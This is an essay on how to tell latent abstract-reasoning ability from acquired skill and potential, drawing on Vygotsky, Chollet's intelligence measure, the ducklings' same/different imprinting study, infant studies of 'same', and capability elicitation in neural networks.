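# Abstract reasoning before training: telling latent ability from acquired skill, and how superhuman potential would show

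## What it means to have an ability before training

Abstract reasoning means working out and applying relations or rules that do not depend on the particular objects involved. Psychologists test for it in children, animal behaviour researchers in crows and bees, and computer scientists in artificial neural networks. In all three fields, a subject can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because nobody has trained it, and the failure looks the same either way.

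Two children can both score zero on an algebra test for different reasons. One is gifted but grew up where nobody counts past five, and she would do algebra easily after some years of ordinary lessons. The other could never learn algebra, whoever taught him. An observer could not tell from the test papers alone which child is which.

The gifted child's home is realistic enough. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that number words in Amazonian languages typically run from "one" to about "four", and *Finger-Counting and Numerical Structure* describes the Mundurukú of Brazil as counting to "about four" and then speaking of a handful. But outsiders can underrate the skills people already have, which is a separate mistake from underrating what they could learn. Earlier accounts gave speakers of Awetý, another Amazonian language, five or ten counting terms. Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and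 colleagues (2026) found a shared system of twenty in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*.

### Skill, potential and latent ability

*Skill* is what a mind can do now, under stated conditions, whatever the source of the ability. *Potential* is what it would be able to do after a stated kind and amount of training. The two children have equal skill in algebra (none) but very different potential. A claim about potential needs to specify the training, because both children would still fail after two hours of lessons, and the difference between them would appear only over years.

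In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), a new translation of an old text, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky describes two children who both test at a mental age of seven, meaning that each solves the problems that seven-year-olds usually solve. When an adult helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one child solves problems two years ahead of the tested level and the other only half a year ahead. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child solves alone and what it solves with help the "zone of proximate development", and held that a child will do alone tomorrow what it does with help today.

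Vygotsky offers the pair as an illustration and gives no data for it. A few hints are also a very small amount of training, and a child who gains little from them might still make a lot of progress in ten years. But it is sensible to give both minds the same help and see which one improves.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a related proposal for machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Skill is only the output of this process. He separates intelligence from skill because a designer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in the answers, can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalises. *Learning efficiency* is how much skill a learner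 gains per unit of experience, given its starting point. This is not quite the same as potential, because a quick learner may level off early and a slow one may end up higher.

A *latent ability* is an ability that ordinary behaviour does not show. Unlike potential, it already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes an example philosophers use, a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet or ball. She keeps her *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability, because she cannot serve there and then. If she were given a racquet and ball on a court, she could serve without any lessons.

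A gifted child who has never been taught algebra has the potential to learn it, but not a latent ability to do it. A pencil and a quiet room would not enable her to solve the problems, because she needs lessons. She may well have a latent capacity to see how things relate, but an algebra test cannot bring that out if she cannot read the symbols. It is easy to confuse "she could become good at this" with the much stronger claim that "she can already do this underneath".

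### Three senses of "untrained"

"Untrained" can mean that a mind has learned nothing. A newborn comes close, though it has already heard voices in the womb. So does an artificial neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers) while those numbers are still random. An ability that is present before the individual has learned anything is *built-in*. For example, a foal walks within hours of birth without being shown how. Both the foal and the random network start with some structure, because evolution shaped the foal's nervous system and engineers chose the network's layout.

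More often, people call a mind untrained when it has learned a great deal but nothing in the subject being tested. Any ability it has in that subject is *transferred* ability. For example, a Spanish speaker who has never studied Italian can get the gist of an Italian newspaper.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far practice in one skill transfers to others. Vygotsky recounts experiments by the psychologists Woodworth and Thorndike in which adults who had become good at judging the length of short lines could not judge long ones. Thorndike concluded that the mind is a collection of many separate abilities, and that practice in one helps another only to the extent that the two share elements. The Gestalt psychologist Koffka held instead that a learner who masters one operation also learns a structural principle that applies well beyond it. If Thorndike was right, a mind with no training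 in a subject should seldom reason well in it. On Koffka's view, almost any rich upbringing would supply some general reasoning, and the gifted child would have picked up a good deal of it before she saw an equation.

A mind with *hidden* ability looks untrained because it has already learned a skill but doesn't show it in ordinary behaviour until the right prompt, cue or light training brings it out. For example, a woman who swears she has forgotten a childhood song might sing the whole verse once somebody hums the opening.

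Networks can also have abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) tested generative models throughout training to see whether they could produce kinds of output outside their training data. Other ways of asking, such as strengthening the component for "blue" in the model's internal version of the request, consistently produced the right outputs from about 6,000 training steps, long before ordinary requests did. A tester who made only ordinary requests at that stage would have missed the ability.

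Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for another. The woman learned her song, so we can't infer from her singing what she was born with. The Spanish speaker succeeded with the newspaper because of decades of using Spanish. The foal's ability to walk is built in, but that is no reason to expect it to be good at anything else.

Suppose the gifted child solves, at her first attempt, a puzzle with coloured stones that has the same structure as an equation. The ability might be built-in. It might come from years of sorting, trading and keeping track of relatives. Or an aunt may have taught her a game just like it, which she has not thought to mention. Each explanation calls for different evidence:

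- To show built-in ability, a researcher must test very close to birth, or test a mind whose whole experience is on record.
- To show transfer, a researcher needs to know what the learner has studied, and that the tested subject was not part of it.
- To show hidden ability, a researcher must use a cue that carries too little information to teach the answer. Otherwise the cue may be a lesson.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) argues that getting a language model to do something by prompting shows that it has the capability, but failing to do so doesn't show that the capability is absent, since another prompt might work. Similarly, a child who fails to answer a badly chosen question may still have the ability it was meant to test.

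### Relations between relations

Consider the analogy *AA is to BB as CD is to EF*. No letter in AA occurs in BB, so comparing letters gets a reader nowhere. Inside each pair, however, there is a relation. The two letters of AA are the same, and so are the two of BB; C differs from D, and E differs from F. Psychologists call these *first-order* relations. The relation between relations, or *second-order* relation, lies one level up, where a reader compares pair with pair: the relation inside AA is the same as the relation inside BB, and the relation inside CD is the same as the relation inside EF. Shoes or bird calls would serve as well as letters. (A reader who knows the alphabet will notice that D follows C and F follows E. That is true, but it takes schooling to see, and the analogy holds without it.)

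*Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* connects second-order judgements with analogical reasoning, and researchers have built a test around them that needs no words, the *relational match-to-sample* task. The subject sees a sample pair, say AA, and must choose between BB and EF. The right choice is BB. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) breaks the task into steps:

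1. Determine whether the two items in one pair are the same. Write s₁ = 1 if they are and s₁ = 0 if they are not.
2. Do likewise for the other pair, which gives s₂.
3. Accept the match exactly when s₁ = s₂.

The reasoning is abstract because the last step uses only the two earlier answers, not the objects.

Researchers disagree about which species can do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports success in humans and chimpanzees but none in other primates or pigeons. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) includes pigeons, crows and baboons among the animals that can apply "same" and "different" to items they have never encountered, which is at least the first-order part of the task. It also finds that their learning is gradual rather than all-or-none.

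A correct match does not prove that the animal saw a relation. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* points out that an animal can succeed by registering how varied each display looks. AA and BB are both visually uniform, so an animal that pairs uniform with uniform will choose correctly. Matching tasks also take a lot of training, which makes it hard to tell what the animal could do beforehand.

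The bumblebee study opens with a question for children, "Duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?" Preschool children often answer "duckling", which resembles the objects already named, while older children say "cub", which preserves the relation. But a child who has never heard the word "cub" cannot give that answer even if she sees the relation, so the question tests vocabulary she had to be taught as well as reasoning.

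### The vocabulary of machine learning

Much of the newer evidence comes from artificial neural networks, where researchers can, at least in principle, control the learner's whole history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the basic terms. A *neural network* passes data through layers of connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on examples. A language model is a neural network that works with text.

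Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, which runs for weeks or months, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. The result is a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* then trains it further on a narrower set of data. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward wanted outputs and penalise unwanted ones. The kind that matters most for reasoning rewards the model when a check shows that its final answer to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, is correct.

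A *prompt* is the text that a user gives the finished model. A model can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, even though answering doesn't change its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared three conditions: an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, and an instruction with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Larger models gained more from the examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats picking up a task this way as a kind of learning. But a model that succeeds after ten examples may have learned the task from them, or may have recognised a task it learned in pre-training, and the unchanged weights are compatible with both explanations. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean any attempt to bring out an ability that a mind already has, whether by prompt, repeated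 sampling or light training. Describing the ten-example case as elicitation therefore assumes the second explanation.

Only a network with random weights is fully untrained. A base model is "untrained" in the sense that nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or solve problems, but it has already learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. If it solves a logic puzzle, the ability may have transferred from computer code and ordinary argument, or it may be a hidden skill that the model learned from solved logic puzzles in that text.

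*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in the training data. In the worst case, the data includes the exact puzzle being tested. The model may then answer from memory, like a student who saw the exam beforehand. Nobody can read through trillions of training examples to check for this.

### How far above average

Scores on human tests are expressed in *standard deviations* (SD), the usual unit of spread. On the common IQ scale, the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so a score of 130 is +2 SD. If scores follow the bell curve, about 16 percent of people score above +1 SD, about 2 percent above +2 SD, and roughly one in 740 above +3 SD. On the same curve, about one person in a billion would score above +6 SD, or about eight people alive today. Test-makers can't check a scale against so few people, so scores many SDs above average are extrapolations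 rather than measurements.

A score in standard deviations also compares a person only with the group used to set the scale. If everyone in that group went to school, the gifted child's low score shows how she compares with people who had lessons she never had.

The evidence on abstract reasoning before training comes from theory, from experiments on newborns, animals and neural networks, and from attempts to elicit reasoning from base models. Researchers have also built tests from unfamiliar problems, observed people without schooling, and compared the brains and behaviour of different species. From that last kind of comparison, one author argued that orcas might have untrained superhuman potential, but later withdrew the argument.

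## Theory: defining potential so that it can be tested

A claim about potential or latent ability concerns what a mind would do in circumstances it has not yet met, so observing the mind as it is now cannot settle the claim. To test it, a researcher has to specify those circumstances and what would count as success in them.

### Succeeding if it tried

An old idea in philosophy is that a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies this idea to machine-learning models. On its account, a model can do X when, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Background conditions are everything around the model that helps or hinders it, such as the wording of the prompt.

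Their example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have guessed, so he has to judge many. If he fails in a dim room, the cause may be the light. Even a perfect score might not show that he has the ability. Kevin may have seen these vases before, with their labels, or he may be separating battered vases from pristine ones when the forgeries happen to be battered. He isn't detecting forgeries in either case, which is why the account includes trying as a condition.

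When Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to do X, they mean only that aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. Their test is whether the answer changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. But if the user changes 23 to 24, the model still outputs 57, so it was repeating a number rather than adding.

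The same thing happens by accident. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that much of its success came from simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples built to make those rules fail.

The account also needs a standard for "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a problem. Below a very small value ε, success is practically impossible, and above a higher value δ, the model can solve the problem reliably. The analyst chooses δ, and many problems may fall between the two. A low success rate can still be informative when guessing would almost never work. A child who picks the one right answer out of a thousand one time in ten is not guessing.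 A single failure is much less informative, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

### How much help is too much

The conditional account is generous because it only requires that *some* conditions exist in which the system succeeds. Suppose a tester gives a girl who has never seen algebra a card with a complete recipe for solving equations like 3x + 4 = 19: subtract the second number from the last, then divide by the first. If she can do arithmetic, she will solve every one. Her answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when the tester rewords the question, so she passes the test for trying. But the algebra came from the card, and she contributed only arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions.

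Harding and Sharadin see this kind of danger. They want to give each model the conditions that suit it best, but they worry about rigged conditions, such as a prompt whose contents the model merely repeats. Their test for whether a model is trying excludes a prompt that contains the answer, but I don't think it excludes one that contains the method.

It would be better to ask how much of the solution the help contains. Spectacles and extra time contain none of it, worked examples contain some, and the recipe card contains nearly all. This is hard to measure exactly, but a useful control is to give the same help to other minds that start without the ability. If the card works for every child who can do sums, the card supplies the algebra. If ten worked examples are enough for one child but don't help nine others, the examples can't be the whole explanation. The successful child either had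 the ability already or learned it unusually fast, and a tester would need to use a smaller hint to find out which.

Training raises the same problem on a larger scale. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a different model, and the new model's success is not, strictly, the original's. They accept, though, that if fine-tuning brings out a skill with very little computing compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. That inference is reasonable for skills that take a long time to learn from scratch, but it is weak for anything quick to teach, since a person can learn a password in a second without having known it before.

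The tester should compare how much training it takes to bring the skill out with how much it takes to teach the skill to a learner who lacks it. If the two amounts are about equal, the training taught the skill.

Claims about potential already specify the training, so they fit the same scheme. For example, 200 hours of algebra lessons become one of the background conditions.

The conditional does not fit every case. Harding and Sharadin discuss a well-known example, a dancer who can dance but flails when she *tries* to, because trying makes her nervous. A different problem arises when the subject never tries. A crow might be able to match patterns on cards but take no interest in cards. The claim that it could match them can't be tested until somebody finds a version of the task that the crow will attempt.

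### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when it uses that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. Likewise, listeners who know how clauses work still fail to follow a sentence with too many nested clauses because they run out of memory.

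When babies drop their favourite toys, they may know nothing about falling, or their hands may just be clumsy. When researchers have them watch puppet shows instead, babies look longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. The difference in looking time shows at least that they can tell the two scenes apart, which the dropped toys would not have revealed.

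Removing an obstacle to performance can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to talk, but that may be because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the grammar. This makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for grammar, though Nim was one animal with one upbringing.

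For comparisons between people and machines, Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on the human, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Image-recognition networks, for example, confidently label certain patterns of meaningless bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than by chance.

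Another of Firestone's cases is less convincing. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't indicate the answer, those networks relied on shape. Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could have used shape but had no need to until their environment required it. But the researchers changed the training rather than the test, so they showed that such networks have the *potential* to rely on shape. Saying that the networks already had this ability is like saying that the gifted child knew algebra before being taught it, because lessons brought it out.

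Firestone also describes a failure that he thinks performance limits can't explain. Nine image networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks had sharp input and only two labels to choose from, so blurry images or unsuitable labels don't explain the failure. This is good evidence about those networks after that training, but much weaker evidence about what another network or different training could achieve.

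The human baseline in a comparison also needs checking. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias that Buckner named "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. An example is comparing an untrained animal with a rested, schooled adult at her best. The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure by finding another performance limit to blame, so that no result can count against the claim of hidden competence. Researchers can guard against this by naming the suspected limit in advance, removing it, and accepting the result, as they did with Nim.

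### Chollet's measure

Competence is about what a mind knows already. Chollet's proposal in *On the Measure of Intelligence* is about how well it learns. For one task and one course of lessons, the core of his formula is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience), or **θ · GD / (P + E)**.

He measures the last three by the length of computer programs. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest program S that solves the task to the required level, and H(S | k) for the length of the shortest program that could produce S from k, where k is whatever is already to hand. Then:

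- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- **P**, for priors, is the share of the solution contained in the learner's starting state: P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S).
- **E**, for experience, adds up the relevant information in each lesson that was new to the learner, again as a share of H(S). Lessons that repeat what a quick learner has already absorbed add nothing to its total.
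- **GD**, generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing for somebody who has the learner's starting state and the shortest program that handles all the practice material perfectly.

For Chollet, generalisation is harder the more the simplest rule that fits the practice examples has to change to handle new ones. He illustrates this with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule is "true above zero". That rule fails when the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A learner that had kept the old points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right.

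The full formula averages over many tasks. It weights each task by a value ω and each course of lessons C by its probability p(C), and counts only the courses that bring the learner up to the required skill:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Suppose a single task has GD = 0.7, and ω, θ and p(C) all equal 1. A learner with P = 0.1 and E = 0.25 scores 0.7 / 0.35 = 2. A second learner with the same priors needs more lessons (E = 0.6) and scores 1. A third needs fewer lessons than the second (E = 0.4) but starts with P = 0.3. It also scores 1, because the formula adds P and E in the denominator, so a head start lowers the score as much as an equal amount of E.

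P, E and GD can at best be estimated, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Measuring a child's experience would also require knowing when, in ten years of sorting and trading, she learned something relevant to algebra. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar enough. That rules out many of the comparisons people most want to make, such as those between a child and a neural network or between a human and a whale. His partial remedy was ARC, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that assume a short list of built-in knowledge and allow only a few examples each.

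It is also unclear what belongs in P. Chollet treats built-in knowledge about the world as a head start to control for, but he regards built-in ways of learning as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is subjective and that the brain's navigation mechanisms could fall on either side. A built-in grasp of "same" and "different" is also hard to classify, so it is unclear whether the measure should control for it as knowledge or count it as part of the learner's intelligence.

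On Chollet's measure, a system that can already do a task before any training scores poorly on it, because it has little left to generalise. A creature born with excellent abstract reasoning would therefore get a low score on the tasks that ability covered. This is sensible in a measure of learning, but it means we can't use the measure to find out whether reasoning is present before training. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

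### Two learners with the same score

Ida and Otto both score 40 out of 100 on an algebra test today. All the numbers in this example are invented. Both started at zero, and each person's score rises quickly at first, then flattens towards a ceiling.

| | Ida | Otto |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of lessons before today | 20 | 100 |
| Score today | 40 | 40 |
| Score after 20 more hours | 53 | 46 |
| Score after 100 more hours | 60 | 62 |
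| Score after 500 more hours | 60 | 87 |
| Ceiling | 60 | 90 |

A score of 40 today could come from a low ceiling and fast learning, or from a high ceiling and slow learning with five times the lessons. Knowing how many hours each student has had helps, but it could also mislead a teacher. Ida has gained two points an hour and Otto 0.4, so she looks like the much better prospect, even if Otto has the higher ceiling.

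If both get the same 20 hours of lessons and are tested again, Ida scores higher. This second test shows who has more potential *given 20 more hours*, but not who has more given 500, where Otto is far ahead. To find that out, the teacher must keep teaching and testing until the curves bend, or assume a shape for them and extrapolate. Real scores also vary from day to day, and with an error of five points either way, the gap between 53 and 46 on the second test could easily vanish.

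Chollet recommends fixing a level of skill that both learners can reach and comparing how much experience each needs to get there. Using lesson hours as a rough measure of experience, Ida needs about 45 hours in total to reach 55 points, and Otto needs about 161. They can't be compared this way at 80 points, because Ida never gets there. But a claim of superhuman potential is usually about the highest level a mind can reach. If one mind can reach levels of reasoning that no human reaches, comparing it with a human at a level both can reach will not show this, and the more capable mind might even need more experience to get there.

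### No learner starts from nothing

The curves differ partly because every learner has a built-in bias toward some solutions over others before it has seen any data.

A learner must start with a bias toward some patterns over others. Suppose ten lamps, each on or off, stand in a row, and a learner has seen nine of them. For every possible arrangement with the tenth lamp on, there is another with the same first nine and the tenth lamp off. Any method of guessing the tenth is therefore right in exactly half of all arrangements, no better than chance. This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch* result. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) states the general result that every learning method does badly on some kind of data, so no completely general-purpose learner can exist.

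Zador's example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. But the formula 2n + (4/3)(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, followed by 42. People choose 10 because they prefer simple rules, a preference they had before they saw this sequence.

Our world isn't a random draw from all possible worlds, so a bias that suits it can be an enormous advantage. Chollet argues that human reasoning is itself quite specialised. Given a small number of points on a flat surface, people find nearly the shortest route through them all. If they have to find the *longest* route, they do worse than a very simple rule, "always go next to the farthest point". (People also spend years taking short cuts, so this doesn't show how much of the bias is there at birth.)

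It follows that no mind can out-reason humans on average across all conceivable problems, weighted equally. One mind could still beat another on every problem anyone cares about. A claim about a mind's potential therefore has to specify the range of problems as well as the mind's training.

### Is evolution a kind of training?

Much of an animal's built-in bias comes from evolution. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome, not from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species dig like their biological parents. Artificial neural networks have needed huge numbers of examples. One network that answered questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. A child asking one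 question a second, day and night, would need about four months to hear as many answers.

One might object that evolution is itself a form of training, because millions of generations of trial and error shaped the spider's brain much as training shapes a network's weights. If so, no animal is untrained, and abstract reasoning before training does not exist.

I think the objection is right that built-in abilities come from somewhere, but wrong in its conclusion. Experiments can separate the effects of the ancestors' past from those of the individual's own past, as the ones with fostered mice did. "Before training" therefore has to mean before the individual's own learning. It would still be remarkable to find a newborn that reasons about relations, even if evolution explained how it came to do so.

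Evolution can also build only limited knowledge into a brain. The genome can't list every connection in a large brain, so it has to carry compressed rules for growing one, a constraint that Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". Chollet adds that natural selection can pass on only information that bears on survival and stays true over long periods. This includes knowledge of objects, places and small numbers, but not algebra. People can learn algebra even though no ancestor's survival depended on it, so at least one evolved species has potential well beyond what selection favoured directly. Whether other species do is an open question.

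It is safer to treat what a base language model knows as learned, although pre-training is sometimes likened to evolution, which would make the model's reasoning built-in. Pre-training can supply solved logic puzzles word for word, and a genome has too little capacity to do that.

In practice, innate and learned abilities are hard to separate. When rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest, their brains immediately form a map of it. Zador notes that the readiness to form maps is innate, but the rats learn the content of each one. A test given even a few hours after birth may therefore measure a mixture of innate and learned ability.

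Weak performance at birth doesn't imply low potential. Zador imagines one species that has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, and another that has 50 percent and needs a month of learning to reach its full ability. If both end up equally capable, the first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. But the second can thrive if learning takes it beyond what instinct alone could reach, and in that case the species with more potential has the less capable newborns.

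## Experiments with newborns and with animals not trained on the task

A newly hatched bird has had little time to learn, so an ability it shows is likely to be built in. Ducklings suit this kind of test because they can already walk and they learn what to follow very fast, without being rewarded. In the first day or two after hatching, a duckling *imprints* on something that moves and follows it from then on. Normally this is the mother, but a duckling that meets a person or a ball instead will follow that.

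### Ducklings that followed a relation

Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, used imprinting to test whether newly hatched mallards notice relations. Each duckling first saw a single pair of objects that were either identical or different in shape or colour. Wright and Kelly (2017) describe the procedure in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*. The pair hung at the duckling's eye level and moved around the edge of a circular arena for 25 minutes. After 30 minutes in the dark, the duckling had 10 minutes in which it could follow either of two new moving pairs, one with matching objects and one with different objects.

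Remembering what the first pair looked like would not have helped the ducklings. Senft explains in *Getting All your Ducklings in a Row* that every object in the colour tests was a ball, and none had a colour from the first session. In the shape tests, every object had the same colour, and none had a familiar shape. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* (2016), a duckling imprints on two spheres and then has to choose between a pair of pyramids and a pair made up of a cube and a cuboid. Neither pair contains a sphere, but the pyramids match each other, as the spheres did.

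*Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (Life Lines, 2016) reports that 32 of 47 ducklings in the shape test followed the pair with the relation they had imprinted on, as did 45 of 66 in the colour test. Both come to 68 percent, where guessing would give 50. The university's announcement overstated this as "about three-quarters". If all 113 ducklings had chosen at random, 77 or more would have followed the pair with the imprinted relation about once in ten thousand attempts.

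That calculation assumes that each duckling had a preference and that the researchers identified it correctly, which critics disputed. If a duckling approaches one pair eleven times and the other nine, researchers have to decide whether that counts as a preference. Langbein and Puppe, who study farm animal behaviour, argued in a published comment that many of the ducklings had approached the pairs at random. *Double doubts on duckling data*, in Cosmos, reports that in their reanalysis the effect held for shape but not for colour. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, also argued that a sounder analysis called the conclusions into question. He told Gizmodo that he had reanalysed the data as an exercise for his students and found that chance could explain the results much more easily than the original paper suggested. But he did not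 say that the effect was absent, and he thought the work would have made a promising pilot study.

In *Response to Comments on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, Martinho and Kacelnik replied that their way of assigning preferences was still the most appropriate for their data and design. They planned to repeat the experiment and described later results, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, as "reassuringly strong".

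Both sides also offered evolutionary explanations. Langbein and Puppe pointed out that eggs hatch at any hour, so a duckling does better to rely on shape than on colour, because shape stays the same in any light. Martinho argued that a mother duck's shape changes constantly as she swims, turns and spreads her wings, so her young need something more flexible than a fixed image. Both explanations are plausible, but they explain different results equally well, so neither adds much to the data. The shape result is better supported than the colour result, and the size of both effects is uncertain.

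Later experiments have not settled whether ducklings compare the two objects in a pair. *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, a 2019 follow-up with the same first author, reports that ducklings can imprint on variety of colour. This supports a simpler explanation of the original result, which the bumblebee study also raised about matching tasks. A duckling could succeed by following whichever new pair looks about as varied as the old one. It would still be generalising beyond particular colours and shapes, but it would not have to compare one object with the other. Sensitivity to variety may not require a complex mechanism, since even some untrained artificial networks contain units that respond to number.

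*Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings* tested sounds separated by a silent gap, instead of objects. When only the length of the gap could guide the choice, ducklings weakly preferred the length they had imprinted on, even with new sounds, but the result was only suggestive. When one option was a recording of duck calls, they chose it regardless of the gap.

A direct repeat of the 2016 experiment would be worth more than either. *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, by Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues, covered 192 imprinting experiments from papers published before 2023. Among the studies that measured which of several objects young animals stayed close to, only the 2016 study tested them with new objects alone. The search missed some papers, but Kacelnik himself co-authored the review and would have known of a close replication.

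### What infants grasp of "same"

A human newborn can't follow instructions, so researchers measure its brain activity, gaze or pupils. *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* (Hochmann, 2022) reviews the findings. Newborns' brains respond in a specific way to strings of syllables that contain two identical ones. Three-month-olds *habituate* to sameness, meaning they lose interest when shown one pair of identical things after another. Between 6 and 18 months, infants can learn to respond in a particular way when two identical things appear, and they respond the same way to new identical pairs.

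The newborn result comes closest to showing a built-in ability, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Babies hear speech before birth, and a brain that merely reacts differently to a repeated sound would distinguish *ba ba* from *ba ko* without representing any relation between the syllables. Older infants show more flexible behaviour, but they have had months of experience.

Hochmann's experiments examined how infants of about 11 months represent the idea of "same". While 192 infants listened to strings of syllables, a camera recorded their pupils, which widen when something unexpected happens. In the first experiment, three-quarters of the strings repeated one syllable four times (*ba ba ba ba*) and the rest ended on a different syllable (*nu nu nu la*). A control group heard equal numbers of both, so Hochmann could distinguish surprise at a broken pattern from a simple reaction to a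 change of sound.

The infants came to expect all the syllables in a string to be the same when strings had four syllables, but not when they had five or six, even though the syllables changed from string to string. They did notice the odd syllable in a string of six when it came fourth instead of last. They failed when the number of syllables varied from one string to the next.

An adult who has understood that all the syllables in a string are the same finds five no harder than four. Hochmann proposes that infants have no separate symbol for the relation, and instead hold each item in its own memory slot, with the same content in every slot (X X X X), until they run out of slots at about four. Each experiment had only 32 infants, half of them in the control group, and Hochmann added the last three experiments after seeing the results of the first three. The pattern needs to be replicated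 elsewhere, but it fits other findings on how much infants of this age can hold in mind.

Hochmann's account also explains why children under about four or five fail relational match-to-sample, in which AA must be matched with BB rather than EF, even though infants can recognise "same" in one pair after another. On this account, an infant can see that *duck, duck* fits the pattern (X X), and a moment later that *cup, cup* fits it too. But X can have only one value at a time, so the infant can't hold both pairs in mind and see that they share a relation.

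The same reasoning applies to the ducklings, whose test closely resembles relational match-to-sample. A duckling sees AA, then chooses between BB and CD. Because it only ever gets one sample, it can check each new pair against "two of the same" and follow whichever fits, without comparing one pair's relation with another's. In the full task, each trial has a new sample, whose items are sometimes identical and sometimes different, so the animal must work out the sample's relation before it knows which pair to look for.

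It is less clear that infants can represent "different". Hochmann's summary of earlier work credits them with both relations, but the findings he describes concern "same". His two slots, X and Y, don't represent "different" either, since they could hold a duck and a cup or two cups. An infant whose pupils widen at *nu nu nu la* may have noticed only that the string did not fit the expected pattern. There would be stronger evidence if infants learned to expect something good after any pair of different things, with no outcome tied to matching pairs, and extended this to new pairs. The ducklings that imprinted on pairs of different objects did something similar, choosing correctly as often as those that imprinted on matching ones, although a preference for varied displays would also explain this.

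### Does a symbol create the ability or bring it out?

Children learn to apply the words "same" and "different" to pairs in their fourth year, and those who understand or use the words are more likely to pass relational match-to-sample. Hochmann notes that nobody has shown that knowing the words causes this success. Children who are more advanced in general could be better at both the words and the task.

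Apes don't pick up words like "same" and "different" at home, so researchers can choose which apes learn symbols for them. The psychologist David Premack worked with chimpanzees that had learned language-like symbols, while Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) tested chimpanzees with no language training, some of which had learned to use tokens for "same" and "different". Apes that have these symbols do better at relational match-to-sample than apes that don't.

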